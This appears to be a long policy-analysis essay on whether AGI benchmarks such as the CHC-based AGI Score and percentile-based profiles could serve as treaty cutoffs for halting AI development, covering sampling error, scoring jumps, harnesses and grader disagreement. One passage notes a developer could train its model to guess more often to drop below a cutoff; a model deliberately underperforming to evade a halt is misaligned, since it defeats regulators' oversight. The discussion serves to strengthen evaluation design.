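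The competition produced new tasks, at least some of them clever, but Google DeepMind does not appear to have published the large human baseline that the protocol requires. *Humanity's First Exam*, released in November 2026, covers elementary tasks that a majority of people can do, which is a much looser human standard than a percentile on each of the ten faculties. Until someone tests a representative sample of people, nobody can draw up the kind of cognitive profile that Burnell and colleagues describe or enforce a cutoff based on one.

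### How many people a percentile needs

The three sources of uncertainty do not include sampling error, the error that comes from testing some people instead of everyone. It is the easiest to calculate. If a system outperforms a share p of n randomly chosen people, the usual 95% interval for the share it would outperform in the whole population is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

If a machine scores at the 99th percentile in a sample of 1,000 people, the interval runs from about 98.4 to 99.6. Two governments that each tested 1,000 people could place the same machine at 98.7 and 99.3 without either making a mistake, and they would then disagree about whether it had reached a treaty's cutoff at the 99th percentile.

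| People tested | Interval for a measured 50th percentile | Interval for a measured 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40.2 to 59.8 | 94.6 to 99.97 |
| 1,000 | 46.9 to 53.1 | 98.4 to 99.6 |
| 10,000 | 49.0 to 51.0 | 98.8 to 99.2 |

With only 100 people, the formula gives an impossible upper limit of 101% at the 99th percentile, so the table shows the result of an exact method instead. That interval reaches almost to 100%, which means the share of people who could beat the system could be anywhere from about one in 20 to almost none.

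Sampling error is a bigger problem when the reference group is skilled adults. Of the 1,000 people in the calculus example, only 100 belonged to that group, so a general sample of 1,000 would give the precision of the table's top row. Testers could recruit only people who know calculus, but they would need a new group for each skill. Checking whether a system was Exceptional (99th percentile) at 20 unrelated skills, with 1,000 people for each, would take 20,000 participants.

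Superhuman, the top level in Morris and colleagues' framework, requires a system to outperform 100% of humans, which no sample can establish. If 0.3% of the population could beat a system, a random sample of 1,000 people would still have a 5% chance (0.997^1,000) of including none of them. A system that outperforms all 1,000 people tested could therefore be worse than 3 million people in every billion. A sample of a million people would reduce this to about 3,000 in every billion. Burnell and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in a footnote. They considered requiring a system to match the best person in the sample, but the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

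Superintelligence at chess can be tested because a program can play the world champion. Nobody has ranked the world's people on negotiation or on remembering events, so broad superintelligence is the hardest level to certify. A treaty could instead compare the machine with a named panel of outstanding people, but outperforming 50 such people is a different standard from outperforming everyone.

Requiring a system to pass on all ten faculties compounds the error. Suppose a system is good enough on each one, and each test correctly passes it with a probability of 0.9. If the errors are independent, the system passes all ten with a probability of 0.9^10, or about 35%, so a halt criterion that required all ten would miss it nearly two times out of three. Each test would have to be right about 99% of the time for the criterion to detect the system with a probability of 0.9.

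The errors would probably not be independent. If the same people took all ten tests and happened to be unusually able, the system's percentiles would all drop together. The chance of passing all ten would then be between 35% and 90%. Drafters could instead require only eight passes out of ten, which raises the chance of meeting the requirement to 93% even with independent errors. But that rule would also halt development over a system with two real weaknesses, and such a system would lack the breadth that the faculties are meant to capture.

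### Whose population sets the baseline

Burnell and colleagues do not say which country or countries their representative sample should come from. For research, a sample from any large country might be adequate. A treaty between the United States, China and others would need a sample that all of them accepted, and these countries' populations differ in ways that affect the percentiles.

Language is the clearest case. On a test of translation from French into English, a system might outscore everyone who doesn't know both languages and 30% of the people who do. It would be at the 93rd percentile in a country where 10% of adults know both, as in the calculus example, but at the 58th in a country where 60% do.

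The taxonomy only partly avoids this. A system needs to master just one language to show reading comprehension, and any further languages count as part of its knowledge. But the taxonomy also includes legal, historical and social-cultural knowledge and the ability to follow social norms, so someone has to decide whose laws and manners the questions cover. An American sample would presumably do better than a Chinese sample on questions about American courts, so a system would rank lower against the Americans.

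Schooling also differs from place to place, so a sample of people who finished upper secondary school is close to the whole adult population where nearly everyone finishes, but a more select group where a third do. The more select group is not necessarily more able, since schools also vary in quality.

Pooling the countries' samples requires choosing how much weight each country gets. Suppose development must halt when a system scores above the pooled median, and a system outperforms 56% of the sample in one country and 40% in another. If the countries count equally, the system is at the 48th percentile, below the cutoff. If they are weighted by population and the first country has three times as many people, the system is at the 52nd percentile and development must halt.

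The rule of equal conditions implies that a system compared with Hindi speakers should get the questions in Hindi. A system that is better in English than in Hindi would then have a higher percentile among English speakers than among Hindi speakers, even if the two groups were equally able.

A treaty could keep a separate baseline for each country and order a halt when a system passes on any of them. That avoids the argument about weights but makes a mistaken halt more likely. With 20 national baselines, each with an independent 5% chance of wrongly passing a system, the chance of at least one wrong pass is 64%. Every government would also have a reason to influence its own sample. One that wanted a halt could recruit weak test-takers to raise the system's percentile. If the treaty instead required a pass on every baseline, one government could block a halt by recruiting strong test-takers.

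## How the Cattell-Horn-Carroll AGI Score is calculated

Hendrycks and colleagues avoid most of these arguments over sampling by setting a kind of exam. They divide the abilities of a well-educated adult into dozens of small tests, fix the standard for many of them in advance, and award up to 100 points in total. They took the list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, the model of human intelligence behind most modern IQ tests.

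### Abilities inferred from human test scores

CHC theory comes from factor analysis, a statistical method for finding patterns in test scores. Suppose 1,000 people take tests of vocabulary, history, jigsaws and map reading. If people with large vocabularies tend to do well in history, and people who are good at jigsaws tend to be good with maps, the analysis will suggest two underlying abilities, which a psychologist might call knowledge and visual processing. Researchers have analysed test scores this way for over a century.

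The theory is named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. Kevin McGrew, who later co-wrote the AGI definition with Hendrycks, combined their models into one with three layers (summarised in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, 2026). The bottom layer has more than 80 narrow abilities, such as judging rhythm. The middle layer groups them into broad abilities, such as auditory processing. General intelligence, or g, is at the top, because people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in the others.

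This work defines general intelligence, but AI researchers have mostly argued about the concept without drawing on the work, as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes. Using an existing theory makes it harder to tailor a definition to a particular system. Aguilera Briones points out that nobody can drop a domain after a system fails it without openly revising the definition. But the theory's independence does not extend to the choices Hendrycks and colleagues made later, when they adapted the tests to AI and decided how many points each was worth.

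One such choice was how to divide the broad abilities. McGrew's table lists 16. Hendrycks and colleagues left out smell, touch and bodily movement, and merged several kinds of speed into one domain. Long-term memory is a single entry in McGrew's table, but they split it into two domains, one for storing information and one for retrieving it, as some other versions of the theory do. Because every domain is worth 10 points, the split gave long-term memory 20 points instead of 10. If the two were combined into one domain, scored as their average, and the resulting nine domains were rescaled to 100, GPT-5 would score 61% instead of 57%.

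### Ten domains of ten points each

The table gives one sample task for each domain, and the points that Hendrycks and colleagues awarded to two OpenAI models.

| Domain | Sample task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the battery's warranty period in a product manual | 6 | 10 |
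| Mathematics | Count someone's pens after they buy several bags of them | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities using only the available flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put the nonsense words from a short list in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Repeat a phone number after two days' worth of other experiences | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses for a pencil as possible in a minute | 4 | 4 |
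| Visual processing | Find a path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether the spoken words "snud" and "snit" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Close every tab in a browser window as quickly as possible | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Hendrycks and colleagues weight the domains equally because they want the score to reward breadth and because they don't know which abilities matter most in a machine. In people, tests of on-the-spot reasoning strongly predict performance on other cognitive tests, which might justify giving reasoning more weight, but the same may not be true of AI systems. They accept that other weightings could be reasonable.

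The weights within each domain vary widely. Transcribing speech is worth 4 points and planning is worth 1, the same as judging simple patterns in music. Hendrycks and colleagues explain few of these differences, though they give visual working memory 4 points because tests in other domains already cover some of the working memory needed for text and sound. A cutoff on the total score would therefore depend on many small judgements about what each ability is worth, and any one of them could put a system over the cutoff.

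### What separates GPT-4 from GPT-5

GPT-5 scores 30 points higher than GPT-4, with gains of 7 points in reasoning, 6 each in mathematics and auditory processing, 4 each in visual processing and in reading and writing, 2 in working memory, and 1 in knowledge. Visual and auditory processing account for a third of the gain. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 zero in both because it could not handle images or sound, so part of the rise reflects new kinds of input and output.

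GPT-5 lost the most points on long-term memory storage, where it scored 0 out of 10. It lost another 7 on speed. GPT-5 reads, writes and does arithmetic faster than people, but it scored zero on the other seven speed tests, many of which involve images or sound. Any time it spends "thinking" about a simple question also counts against it.

Khoja and Hiscott (2025) give more detail on the other losses in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*. Khoja also co-wrote the AGI definition. GPT-5 hallucinated (made up an answer) on more than 30% of questions in SimpleQA, which tests recall of obscure facts without internet search. On part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, it scored 70.8%, while people averaged 88.9%. On MindCube, which tests whether a model can keep track of where things are, it scored 59.7%, up from 38.8% for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

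These results are now old. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, more than a year before GPT-6 Astra, but Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their website in August 2026. Nobody appears to have published an AGI Score for a 2026 model, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used the original figures in November 2026. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) covers slightly newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, but it uses 17 other benchmarks that don't test the same ten domains.

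Only predictions are available for newer models. Todd expected GPT-5.4 to do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, if it ran in an agentic harness, the software that gives a model tools and lets it work through a task in many steps. Khoja forecast a 50% chance that some company would publicly release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on Khoja and Hiscott's article, Khoja reported being more confident in that forecast after seeing the latest models. If a treaty used the score today, current systems would first have to be tested, because GPT-5's 57% does not indicate how close they are to a cutoff.

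### How a system earns its points

The appendices to Hendrycks and colleagues' paper set out the standard for each ability. Some of the standards are precise.

| Ability | Points | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 2 | Top grade in two of three subjects on Advanced Placement exams, which American high-school students take for college credit |
| Writing | 3 | At least 4 out of 6 on essay questions from the GRE, a test for applicants to graduate school |
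| Arithmetic | 2 | Above 95% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems |
| Induction | 4 | 90th percentile on Raven's matrices, both in pictures and in words |
| Adaptation | 1 | Fewer than 15 errors in sorting cards by an unstated rule that changes without warning |
| Avoiding hallucinations | 4 | Hallucination rate below 5% on SimpleQA |
| Visual reasoning | 2 | Above 80% on each of five tests |
| Speech recognition | 4 | Fewer than 5.83% of words wrong on clear recordings (2 points) and fewer than 12.69% on harder ones (2 more) |

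Hendrycks and colleagues cap the credit for science because they want to test for appreciable knowledge and don't expect anyone to know every subject. A system that earns the top grade in chemistry and biology gets full marks for science even if it fails physics. The same cap applies to social science, where two of five subjects are enough, and to history, where two of four are enough. A system can therefore earn all 6 points for these three areas by passing 6 of the 12 subjects.

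Raven's matrices are grids of shapes with one missing, and the test-taker works out the pattern to fill the gap. Hendrycks and colleagues keep two private sets of these puzzles and present each in pictures and in words. For each format, a system gets 0 points below the 50th percentile of people, 1 point between the 50th and the 90th, and 2 points from the 90th up. GPT-5 got 2 of 4 points. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models did worse than most people on the pictures but better than most on the same puzzles in words, which suggests GPT-5 earned both points on the verbal version.

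A system earns points for long-term memory storage by recalling something in a new session, after "48 hours' worth of experiences" or a week's worth, depending on the test. It might have to answer questions about a 3,000-word story, match voices to names, or keep using the Oxford comma because a user asked it to a week earlier. It is unclear what counts as 48 hours' worth of experiences for a machine that can read a novel in seconds. The rules also ban external tools such as internet search, but it is unclear whether a file in which the system keeps notes counts as one. If such files are allowed, a system with the better harness Todd had in mind could earn most of these points; otherwise, the model itself would have to retain what it learned.

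For many other abilities, the appendices give examples but no pass mark. A tester might ask a system to find Waldo in a crowded picture, draw an eight-legged horse, or speak a line from a song without sounding robotic, and then decide whether it is proficient. About 45 of the 100 points depend on a numerical standard in the appendices. Another 4, for visual perception, depend on one only in part, because just two of the five tasks have a numerical standard. Another 15, for speed and most kinds of fluency, depend on matching a typical well-educated adult, but the appendices don't specify that adult's speed or fluency. The remaining 36 points have only examples.

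Meeting some of the numerical standards is enough to earn the points, provided the system hasn't simply memorised the answers. Others must be met but may not be enough, and a few only suggest proficiency, so graders keep some discretion throughout.

### Small improvements and large jumps

A system with a hallucination rate of 5.1% on SimpleQA gets no points for avoiding hallucinations. If its developer reduces the rate to 4.9%, which on a 1,000-question test means 49 made-up answers instead of 51, its AGI Score rises by 4 points, provided the tester finds no other reason to withhold them. Reducing the rate from 30% to 5.1% would be a far greater improvement but would not raise the score.

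The visual reasoning rule can rank a weaker system above a stronger one. A system that scores 81% on all five tests gets both points, while a system that scores 95% on four tests and 80% on the fifth, for an average of 92%, gets none because each score must be above 80%.

Several small improvements can raise the total score by several points. Suppose a system scores 78 and narrowly misses four standards. Its hallucination rate is 5.1%, it scores 79% on one of the visual reasoning tests (and passes the rest), it is at the 89th percentile on Raven's matrices shown as pictures, and it gets 12.7% of words wrong on the harder recordings. The next version does slightly better and meets all four standards, which adds 4, 2, 1 and 2 points and brings the total to 87. A treaty with a cutoff at 85% would then require a halt, even though users might hardly notice a difference between the two versions.

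Another weakness of the hallucination rule is that it sets no minimum for correct answers. A model could get its hallucination rate below 5% by declining to answer most questions. Conversely, a developer that wanted to stay under a treaty's cutoff could train its model to guess slightly more often. If the model's rate was just below 5%, this would lower the score by 4 points without changing the model's other abilities.

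Finer scoring would remove many of these jumps. For example, a system could earn part of the 4 points as its hallucination rate fell from 30% to zero. The total would then follow gradual progress more closely, although a treaty with a cutoff of 85% would still treat a score of 84.9% differently from one of 85%.

### A cutoff at 100% and a cutoff at 90%

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as a score of 100%, so that is the obvious cutoff for a treaty to stop AI development at AGI. Reaching it would require full marks on every test. Under such a treaty, a developer could continue working on a system that scored 99% because it could do everything except keep a musical beat.

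Most people would miss this cutoff too. Full marks require a 90th-percentile score on Raven's matrices. The system must also solve competition-level algebra problems and produce short, realistic videos, which nobody can do without tools. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered all the tested areas, not just someone with a college degree. This is a much higher standard than "a well-educated adult" suggests. Todd still doubted that meeting it would be enough, guessing that some of the abilities an AGI needs are hard to benchmark.

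A lower cutoff would avoid waiting for the last few points, but a system could then qualify despite a serious gap. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a system that scores 90%, with full marks in nine domains and zero in the tenth, long-term memory storage. They say it would still be "functionally impaired by a form of 'amnesia'", because it would have to relearn the context in every new session. A treaty with a cutoff at 90% would require a halt if this system were built.

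A system with full marks for memory that could neither hear nor speak would fall below the same cutoff. It would lose 10 points for auditory processing and at least 3 for working memory, because some of those tests also use sound, so it could score at most 87%. But a system that can learn from its work for months, even if it communicates only in text and images, may well be more capable in practice than one that forgets everything overnight.

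The amnesia case could easily come up. Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary research and engineering to close every gap except long-term memory storage, which they thought needed a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models. If they are right and the breakthrough comes last, scores will level off at 90%. A cutoff at 90% would then apply as soon as developers had closed the other gaps, while one at 91% would not apply until the breakthrough gave systems some long-term memory.

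Developers can partly hide the gap in the meantime by connecting a model to a search tool or giving it a working memory large enough to hold an entire codebase or a long conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they are costly and break down on tasks that build on days or weeks of experience. That may be a good reason to withhold the points from a system claimed to be AGI, but it is a weaker reason in a treaty, because a workaround that succeeds for several days might be enough to cause concern.

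### Fourati's alternative to the plain sum

The amnesia case arises because the score is a sum, so strengths in some domains can make up for a complete absence of ability in another. Fourati objects that human intelligence and complex machines both depend on their weakest parts. Hendrycks and colleagues use a sum even though they make a similar point when they compare a mind to an engine held back by its worst components.

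Fourati replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages. Let s₁ to s₁₀ be the ten domain scores as fractions, so that 7 points out of 10 is 0.7. For any number p other than zero, the average is

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p).

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average that gives the AGI Score. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. At p = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so Fourati uses the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. For example, a system tested in only two domains that scored 100% in one and 25% in the other would average 62.5% at p = 1, 50% at p = 0 and 40% at p = −1.

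The final measure is the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1:

coherence score = ½ ∫ M(p) dp, from p = −1 to p = 1.

A domain score of zero would make M(p) zero whenever p is zero or negative, so Fourati replaces zeros with 0.000001.

By this measure, GPT-5 scores 24% and GPT-4 scores 7%. Fourati used an earlier set of scores in which GPT-5's total was 58%; the 57% profile in the table above gives about 23%. The amnesiac system's score falls from 90% to about 38%.

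| Profile | AGI Score | Coherence score (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 as published | 57% | 23% |
| GPT-5 with 1 point for memory storage | 58% | 48% |
| Full marks except 0 for memory storage | 90% | 38% |
| Full marks except 1 for memory storage | 91% | 77% |
| 4 points in every domain | 40% | 40% |

The coherence score deals with the amnesia case, but it adds larger jumps than the ones it inherits. A system can earn 1 point for memory storage by accurately repeating short pieces of text, such as a phone number or a limerick, after the 48-hour delay. If GPT-5 had passed that test with no other change, its coherence score would have more than doubled. The measure also ranks a system with 4 points in every domain slightly above one with full marks in nine domains and no long-term memory, which few people would call a fair ranking of their abilities.

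Much of this comes from the floor, the small value that replaces zeros. If Fourati had used 1% instead of 0.000001, the amnesiac system would score about 56% instead of 38%. There is no obvious reason to prefer one floor to the other, and a treaty that used the formula would have to specify the floor as well as the cutoff.

Fourati argues that the coherence score matches results on difficult reasoning tests better than the ordinary average does. GPT-5 has a coherence score of 24% and an ordinary average of 58%, and versions of the model scored 10% to 18% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. GPT-4's coherence score of 7% is close to the 6% it scored on another hard benchmark. But this compares only two models, on tests with different scales, and any measure that gave low scores would have matched about as well. Fourati also says no single number can fully capture general intelligence, and recommends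 reporting the ordinary average next to the coherence score.

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) combines a weighted geometric mean with minimum levels for memory and reasoning. A treaty could set minimums without using a geometric mean. If it required a total of 90% and at least 5 points in every domain, the amnesiac system would not meet the criterion, and drafters would not need to choose a floor for zero scores. However, the minimums would also delay the halt by making the criterion harder to meet.

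Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting a system's cognitive profile across the ten domains as well as its total score, which they provide for convenience and admit could be misleading. The profile would show the amnesia. It would also show that GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, even though its total was only 57%. A government watching for particular abilities would want to know this long before the total reached any cutoff.

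## Whether two testers would reach the same score

A treaty could rely on the AGI Score only if honest testers in different countries gave the same system nearly the same score. Hendrycks and colleagues did not design the score for this. They expect people to grade systems by hand with the best tests available at the time. Different people can publish different estimates, and readers can decide whether a grader's judgement was reasonable. This keeps the definition from going out of date along with any one benchmark, but it also means that two honest testers could follow the rules and give the same system different scores.

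How much two testers' scores would differ is unknown. Nobody appears to have published an independent regrading of GPT-4 or GPT-5, or a study in which several people scored the same system. Fourati's alternative measure takes the published domain scores as given.

The only published total for GPT-5 has already changed from 58%, the figure Fourati used, to 57%. Hendrycks and colleagues give 57% on their website and in the current paper's abstract and summary table, but the paper's discussion section still gives 58%. The paper does not explain whether someone regraded an ability or corrected an addition error. One small ability, such as planning, is worth a single point. Under a treaty with a cutoff at 58%, that point would have decided whether GPT-5 triggered a halt.

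### Chance, and the choice of questions

Because AI systems are partly random, the same system can pass a test on one attempt and fail it on the next. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* notes that this is worst for complex tasks with many steps. If a system gets each step of a 20-step task right 97% of the time, it will complete the whole task only 54% of the time (0.97^20), so two testers who each run the test once will disagree about half the time.

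Two testers could each run a test several times, but they would then have to agree on how to count the attempts. For example, the scoring rules don't specify a number of attempts for the card-sorting test. If a system passes it half the time, a tester who allows five attempts and counts the best will award the point 97% of the time, while one who requires success on all five will award it 3% of the time.

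Two testers can also reach different scores because they draw different questions. Suppose a system makes up answers to 4.5% of all the questions that a hallucination test might include, and it passes if it makes up answers to less than 5% of the questions drawn. If two testers each draw 1,000 fresh questions, each has about a 24% chance of drawing a set on which the system fails, so they will reach different verdicts 37% of the time. When they do, this test alone will make their totals differ by 4 points.

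### Wording and format

Some changes to a test that people hardly notice can greatly change a model's score. Khoja and Hiscott describe an engineer who enlarged the puzzles in an ARC-AGI benchmark without changing their logic, which made models perform much worse. They also report that top models scored 15 to 40 points higher on Raven's matrices when the problems were given in words rather than pictures.

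The AGI Score gives equal weight to the pictures and the text, which prevents a tester from choosing whichever format suits the system. But someone still has to write the text. One tester might describe a puzzle as a list of shapes with their sizes and positions. Another might write that "the triangle grows from left to right", which makes the puzzle easier by giving away part of the answer.

Averages can hide this kind of sensitivity. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, discusses an experiment by Zhang and colleagues that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. They made 32 comparisons, each for one model on one benchmark. In the median comparison, the average score moved by less than 1 percentage point, but scores on individual questions moved by nearly 7 points on average. Some questions became harder for the model and others easier, so most of the changes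 cancelled out. (Reynolds cautions that the comparisons share questions and related models, so they are not 32 independent experiments.)

Two testers who used a whole benchmark would therefore probably get similar averages despite small differences in wording. Their scores are less likely to agree on the many abilities for which Hendrycks and colleagues provide only a few sample tasks. With three or four questions, the effects of wording are unlikely to cancel out, and a single changed answer may decide whether a tester considers the system proficient.

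### Thinking time and the ARC-AGI-3 results

Many current models can spend more or less time working on a question before they answer. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) describes tests of that model at five levels of effort, from no reasoning to "xhigh". If a tester reports a score for "GPT-5.5" without giving the level, another tester won't know which level to use to repeat the test.

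Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5 in "Auto" mode, which automatically sets how long the model reasons. This is a reasonable way to measure what ordinary users get, but OpenAI can change the software that controls this setting, so a later tester who selects the same mode may not get the same behaviour.

Setting the effort by hand creates another problem, because more thinking tends to help with reasoning but slows the system on the speed tests. A tester could use maximum effort for reasoning and none for speed, then add up the results. That total would be higher than the system could reach at any single setting. The published rules don't require testers either to keep one setting throughout or to change it between tests.

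The harness can matter even more. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. According to *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, an article from the research and consulting firm Forrester, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the harness of ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark. With OpenAI's own harness, which improved the model's memory, it scored 99.9%, or 37.2 points higher.

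If a treaty had set a cutoff at 80% on this benchmark, the model would have reached it with one harness but not the other. Repeating the tests would not have narrowed the gap between the testers' scores, because each would have kept getting roughly the same result.

Which harness is correct depends on the purpose. Governments worried about what a system can do have good reason to use the higher score, since somebody has shown that the model can reach it. Governments comparing models from two companies would want the same harness for both. A developer usually knows best how to get the most out of its own model, so reaching the higher score may also depend on the developer's help.

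The effect on the AGI Score would probably be much smaller. Hendrycks and colleagues link ARC-AGI-3 to adaptation, which is worth only 1 point, and a system can earn that point by sorting cards. But a harness that improves memory or lets a model check its work could also help with planning and other abilities.

### Three meanings of "hallucination rate"

Testers can agree on a system's answers and still calculate different results. The AGI Score gives 4 points for a "hallucination rate" below 5% on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, but doesn't define the rate. Khoja and Hiscott use it to mean the share of all questions that a model answers with something made up. Another tester could calculate the share of wrong answers among only the questions the model didn't decline.

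Artificial Analysis's own hallucination benchmark, AA-Omniscience, uses a third definition. It measures how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, counting only the questions the model did not answer correctly. The table applies all three definitions to two imaginary systems that are each asked 1,000 questions.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 900 | 300 |
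| Wrong answers | 48 | 70 |
| Questions declined | 52 | 630 |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 4.8% | 7.0% |
| Wrong answers as a share of answers given | 5.1% | 18.9% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | 48% | 10% |

System A earns the 4 points under the first definition and loses them under the second. The third definition reverses the ranking of the two systems, because A rarely lacks an answer but guesses about half the time when it does. Each definition is useful. The first shows how often a user will receive a false answer, while the third shows how a system behaves when it lacks an answer.

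Drafters can easily prevent this disagreement by adding a sentence that defines the rate. They would have to look for similar gaps in every other test, though, and some may only show up when two testers compare their results.

### Where the system ends

Drafters would also need to define the system being tested. An AI product may combine a model with a search engine, a calculator, a program that runs code and a store of notes about the user. Testers can examine the model alone or the whole product.

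Hendrycks and colleagues switch off external tools when testing abilities worth at least 20 of the 100 points, to measure the system's own knowledge and memory.

| Ability | Points | Rule on tools |
|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 2 | No external tools |
| Current affairs | 1 | Search allowed |
| Arithmetic | 2 | No tools |
| Working memory for text | 2 | No external tools |
| Long-term memory storage | 10 | No external tools |
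| Avoiding hallucinations | 4 | No external tools |

Some other abilities, including algebra and calculus, have no such rule, so one tester might let a model write and run a short program to solve an equation while another might not.

Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools. They argue that isolating the model is becoming impractical, because companies often don't disclose how their products work and the parts may be hard to separate. Testing the model alone would also reveal less about how the product performs in use. They acknowledge that a model then appears more intelligent when someone builds a better harness around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

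The choice matters most for long-term memory storage, which GPT-5 failed completely. Suppose a product scores 84 of the 90 points available in the other nine domains, and it saves written notes after each conversation and looks them up in the next one. Tester A considers the notes an external tool, switches them off and awards no points for memory, while Tester B considers them part of the product and leaves them on.

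With its notes, the product could plausibly earn 7 of the 10 memory points. It could write down a user's preferences, the steps of a procedure, the plot of a story, the plot of a film, what happened in earlier conversations, a phone number and a list of words, and each of these falls under a different 1-point test. It would probably still miss the other 3 points, which require matching names with voices and faces and reproducing a complicated diagram. Tester A's total is 84 and tester B's is 91. If the cutoff is 90, only tester B will report that the system has met it.

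Hendrycks and colleagues would probably side with tester A, since they regard looking things up in a database as a poor substitute for real memory. But they also suggest that a proper long-term memory might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A tester without access to a product's internals may be unable to tell whether it remembered a birthday by changing its weights or by saving a note. Governments would therefore need access to the internals of each other's systems to enforce tester A's rule. Tester B's rule requires less access, but a company could raise or lower a score by adding or removing a feature.

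The product may also change between two tests. Reynolds points out that results for one version of a system don't automatically apply to a later version, even if its name stays the same. If an American team tests a chatbot in March and a Chinese team tests it in May, an update in April may explain any difference in their scores. The teams would have to test the same frozen copy, so the developer would have to keep one and give both teams access.

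### Questions the system has seen before

Many tests behind the AGI Score are public, so a model's training data may include their questions and answers. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that companies sometimes train on material very similar to the tests. They advise testers to rephrase the questions or replace them with similar ones, and they make many of the points conditional on checks for memorisation.

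"A Definition of AGI" doesn't specify how much a system's performance must drop on rephrased questions before it loses points. Suppose a system needs to score above 95% to earn the 2 points for arithmetic, and it scores 97% on the original problems but 93% on a rephrased set. One tester concludes that the system had memorised some answers and withholds the points. Another thinks that rephrasing made a few problems ambiguous and awards them. Either could be right, and a third tester who rephrased the problems differently might have found no drop.

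Private questions reduce this problem but make results harder to reproduce. A tester who doesn't have Hendrycks and colleagues' private Raven's matrices can't repeat their measurement, and has to find or write other puzzles and then establish how well people do on them. If the new puzzles are slightly harder for machines but not for people, the same system will score at a lower percentile.

Sharing the private puzzles with every government would solve that, but each copy would make a leak more likely. If the puzzles leaked between January and June, a team that tested a system in January might find that it couldn't solve them, while a team that tested its successor in June might be measuring how well the successor had memorised them.

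### What graders decide

For some abilities, a person has to judge the quality of what the system produces. Hendrycks and colleagues want a synthetic voice to sound natural and a conversation to flow without long delays or too many interruptions. They also want an image of Abraham Lincoln touching his toes, barefoot, while George Washington does chin-ups in boots. One grader may accept a picture in which Lincoln's fingers stop just above his feet, and another may reject it. Hendrycks and colleagues say their examples don't cover everything, so graders may decide that a system lacks an ability even if it succeeds at every example.

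Scoring rules can magnify a small disagreement. Visual perception consists of five tasks, and a system gets 2 points if it is proficient at at least one and 4 if it is proficient at all five. If two graders agree that a system can recognise images, describe them, spot what is odd about them and detect impossible events in videos, but disagree about whether its descriptions of short video clips are good enough, their scores will differ by 2 points.

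Disagreements about individual abilities might partly cancel out if one grader is stricter about voices and the other about pictures. But some people are stricter in general. If 12 abilities worth 1 point each are borderline, a lenient grader could award all 12 points and a strict one none. The abilities also overlap. Hendrycks and colleagues note that understanding a film takes vision, hearing and working memory. A grader's opinion of how well a system follows films may therefore affect its marks in more than one domain.

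Exam boards face the same difficulty with human examiners, so they train graders and have two people mark the same paper. This would work here too, but somebody has to write the marking instructions first. Reynolds describes one way to write them, using an invented example of a law firm testing an AI research assistant. Before seeing any answers, two lawyers independently list the legal authorities that a good answer must cite. They record their differences, try to settle them, and mark a case as disputed if they can't agree. Other people then score the answers without knowing how the assistant produced them.

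Governments have only begun to compare their testing methods. In November 2024, the AI safety institutes of the United States, Britain and Singapore tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, in the first joint exercise of an international network of such institutes. The tests covered academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and whether the model made things up when it answered from a supplied text. The institutes reported that small differences in method could affect the results. The conditions were favourable, since the three governments were on good terms and anyone could download the model. Rival governments would be more likely to disagree if they were testing a secret model on all the abilities in a 100-point AGI score.

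### How often two testers would disagree

How much all this affects a treaty depends on the standard error of measurement, which is the typical distance between a tester's score and the system's true score. Nobody has measured it for the AGI Score, but a rough example shows how it could reach 3 points.

Suppose a system is borderline on 15 abilities, and each has a 50% chance of earning its points from any given tester. One is worth 4 points, two are worth 2 points each, and the other 12 are worth 1 point each. If an ability worth k points has an even chance of being awarded, it adds k²/4 to the variance, which is the square of the standard error. The total variance is

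4²/4 + 2 × (2²/4) + 12 × (1²/4) = 4 + 2 + 3 = 9,

and the standard error is √9, or 3 points.

This assumes the 15 results are independent. If the 12 small abilities all depend on whether the grader is strict or lenient, they behave like a single ability worth 12 points and add 36 to the variance instead of 3. The standard error is then √42, or about 6.5 points.

Suppose a treaty sets a cutoff at 90 and two testers score the same system independently, with errors that follow a bell curve. If each tester has a probability q of finding that the system meets the cutoff, the probability that they disagree is 2q(1 − q).

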